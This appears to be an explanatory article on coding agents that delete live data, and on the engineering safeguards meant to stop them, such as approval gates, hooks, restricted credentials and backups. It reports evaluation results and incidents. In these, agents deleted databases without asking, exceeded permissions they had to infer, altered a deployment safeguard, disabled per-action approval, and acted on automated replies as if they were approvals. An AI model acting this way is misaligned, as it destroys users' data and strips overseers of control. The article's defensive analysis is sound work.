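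OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past Codex coding tasks, using a language model to simulate the tool results. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, a category that includes deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's rate is about one in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents did 200 such tasks a day would see one flagged run about every eight days, although OpenAI warns that its internal work differs from other companies'.

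Another test is closer to the problem of business context. OpenAI gave Astra a series of related tasks in its harness for always-on agents, called dots. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to infer the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI found no severe breaches, but it found moderate ones in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of those with ten. In a separate test where conditions changed during a task, Astra responded correctly in all 17 cases where permission changed explicitly. Astra therefore seems much better at respecting limits it can read than limits it has to infer, and the price promise may well be one it has to infer.

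In May 2026, Anthropic also reported that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. A month later, it acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions in service of a user's goals. A summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, gives rates of destructive behaviour in tests set in Claude Code of 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview and 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. The testers supplied the start of the model's output in these tests, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in normal sessions.

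### Gates as ordinary engineering

Companies needed protection from mistaken deletions long before coding agents existed, and most of the safeguards are familiar ones. An approval gate blocks an action until a person approves it. The other measures below limit what the agent can do or make its mistakes easier to repair:

| Safeguard | How it works | Use in the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | The harness shows a person the command and waits for an answer | Could have shown Grigorev what Terraform was about to delete |
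| Hook before a tool runs | A script checks each proposed command and blocks any that match a rule | Could have blocked database changes during Lemkin's freeze |
| Restricted credentials | The agent's access lets it read live data but not change or delete it | Could have prevented all three deletions |
| Deletion protection or delay | The database or cloud provider refuses to delete, or waits before doing so | Could have stopped or reversed the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club |
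| Review before merging | Another person approves code before it joins the team's main version | Little use, because these deletions came from commands, not merged code |
| Separate backups | Copies stay where the agent's access does not reach | Would have made recovery easier in every case |

On a developer's computer, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no network access where it can edit files only in the current project. The user can approve commands outside the sandbox or expand the agent's access. Deploying software often requires one of these steps, so the defaults offer less protection during deployment, when the stakes are high.

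After his loss, Grigorev stopped letting agents run any Terraform commands. The agent can help write a plan, but he reviews it and runs any destructive command himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's service, moved the state file off his laptop and set up backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automated process creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. Before the loss, he had believed he had backups but had never fully tested restoring one.

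### Rules that do not depend on the agent's judgment

A clarifying question depends on the agent noticing that it may be missing something, but an approval gate doesn't. If every deletion from the live database requires approval, the agent needs that approval whether it is unsure or completely confident.

Suppose agents propose 20 deletions from live data in a year, and one of them would break customer contracts. Reviewing all 20 at 15 minutes each takes five hours, compared with the 20 hours assumed earlier for correcting one set of invoices. Requiring approval for these deletions is therefore worthwhile, even though 19 of the 20 reviews find nothing. Requiring it for every file edit would take far more time and prevent much less harm, because developers can undo most edits.

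OpenAI's confirmation policy is written as a fixed rule, but it works only if the model recognises that an action falls under it and then complies. A spending limit set by the bank does not depend on the model doing either.

A company should also keep its most important approval gates in systems that the agent has no permission to edit, because the agent may otherwise change them. In one of OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks, a user asked for an emergency release of unreviewed code, and Astra altered the deployment safeguard that blocked it. In another, Astra turned off approval for individual actions while setting up an automated helper. Both behaviors were rare.

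An approval gate also has to verify who is approving. The same system card reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). A company can avoid this by having its own system check that a named person has approved the action, instead of letting the agent interpret a reply.

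### Approving by habit

Even a gate that always stops the agent depends on how carefully a person reads the request. A developer who has just approved 50 harmless commands may pay little attention to the 51st.

The studies of everyday use by Anthropic and by Tang and colleagues suggest that people tire of constant approval requests, but neither measures how often people approve something without reading it. A high approval rate wouldn't show this either, because most requests should be approved. A company could measure it by occasionally inserting a request that is clearly wrong but harmless if approved, and counting how many people reject it.

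Grigorev's case shows that a user can pay attention and still let a destructive command run. He stopped Terraform when it created too many resources. But when Claude later said it would run the destroy command, he read its reason, found it logical and let it continue. The message did not say that the command would delete the live database. A useful approval request should therefore state the action's effect as well as the agent's reason for it, for example "This will delete 14 resources, including the course database" (the number is invented).

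Fewer approval requests should also help. Suppose a developer gets 100 requests a day, one of which is harmful, and reads only ten of them carefully. If the harmful one looks like the rest, the chance of catching it is 10%. If the harness requests approval only for actions involving live data, payments or publication, the developer might get three requests a day and could read them all.

Some products, such as Claude Code's Auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, use a second model to review actions instead of a person, which avoids lapses caused by boredom. But when OpenAI tested Auto-review for dots on actions it should have rejected, the reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised. A second model also can't detect that a clean-up breaks the price promise if it was never given that promise.

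### What a gate misses

Even if every safeguard listed in the table works, the old customers could still receive the wrong invoices. The agent could leave the old price table alone but make what looks like a simplification to the billing code, changing a few lines so that the program always reads prices from the new table.

The harness allows the change because it is an ordinary file edit. A hook that checks for deletions finds none, and the agent never needs access to the live database. The tests pass, and a colleague who doesn't know about the contracts approves the code because it is shorter and works. The company then releases the new version through its normal process, and the next invoices are wrong. The company can restore the old prices from backups, but it can't take back invoices it has already sent.

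A review helps only if the reviewer knows the rule that a change might break, such as a pricing promise in a contract. A team can require someone responsible for contracts to approve any change to the billing code, which works even if neither the agent nor the developer knows about the promise. But that person may not read code well enough to understand a few changed lines in a price table.

Showing them the effect on customers would be more useful. Before a release, the company's systems could calculate the next invoices with both the old and the new code, using a copy of the customer data, and block the release if any amount changes. A clean-up should not change what anyone pays, so the comparison would flag the old customers even if nobody had written down the promise. The contracts team could then check a list of those customers with both prices beside each name.
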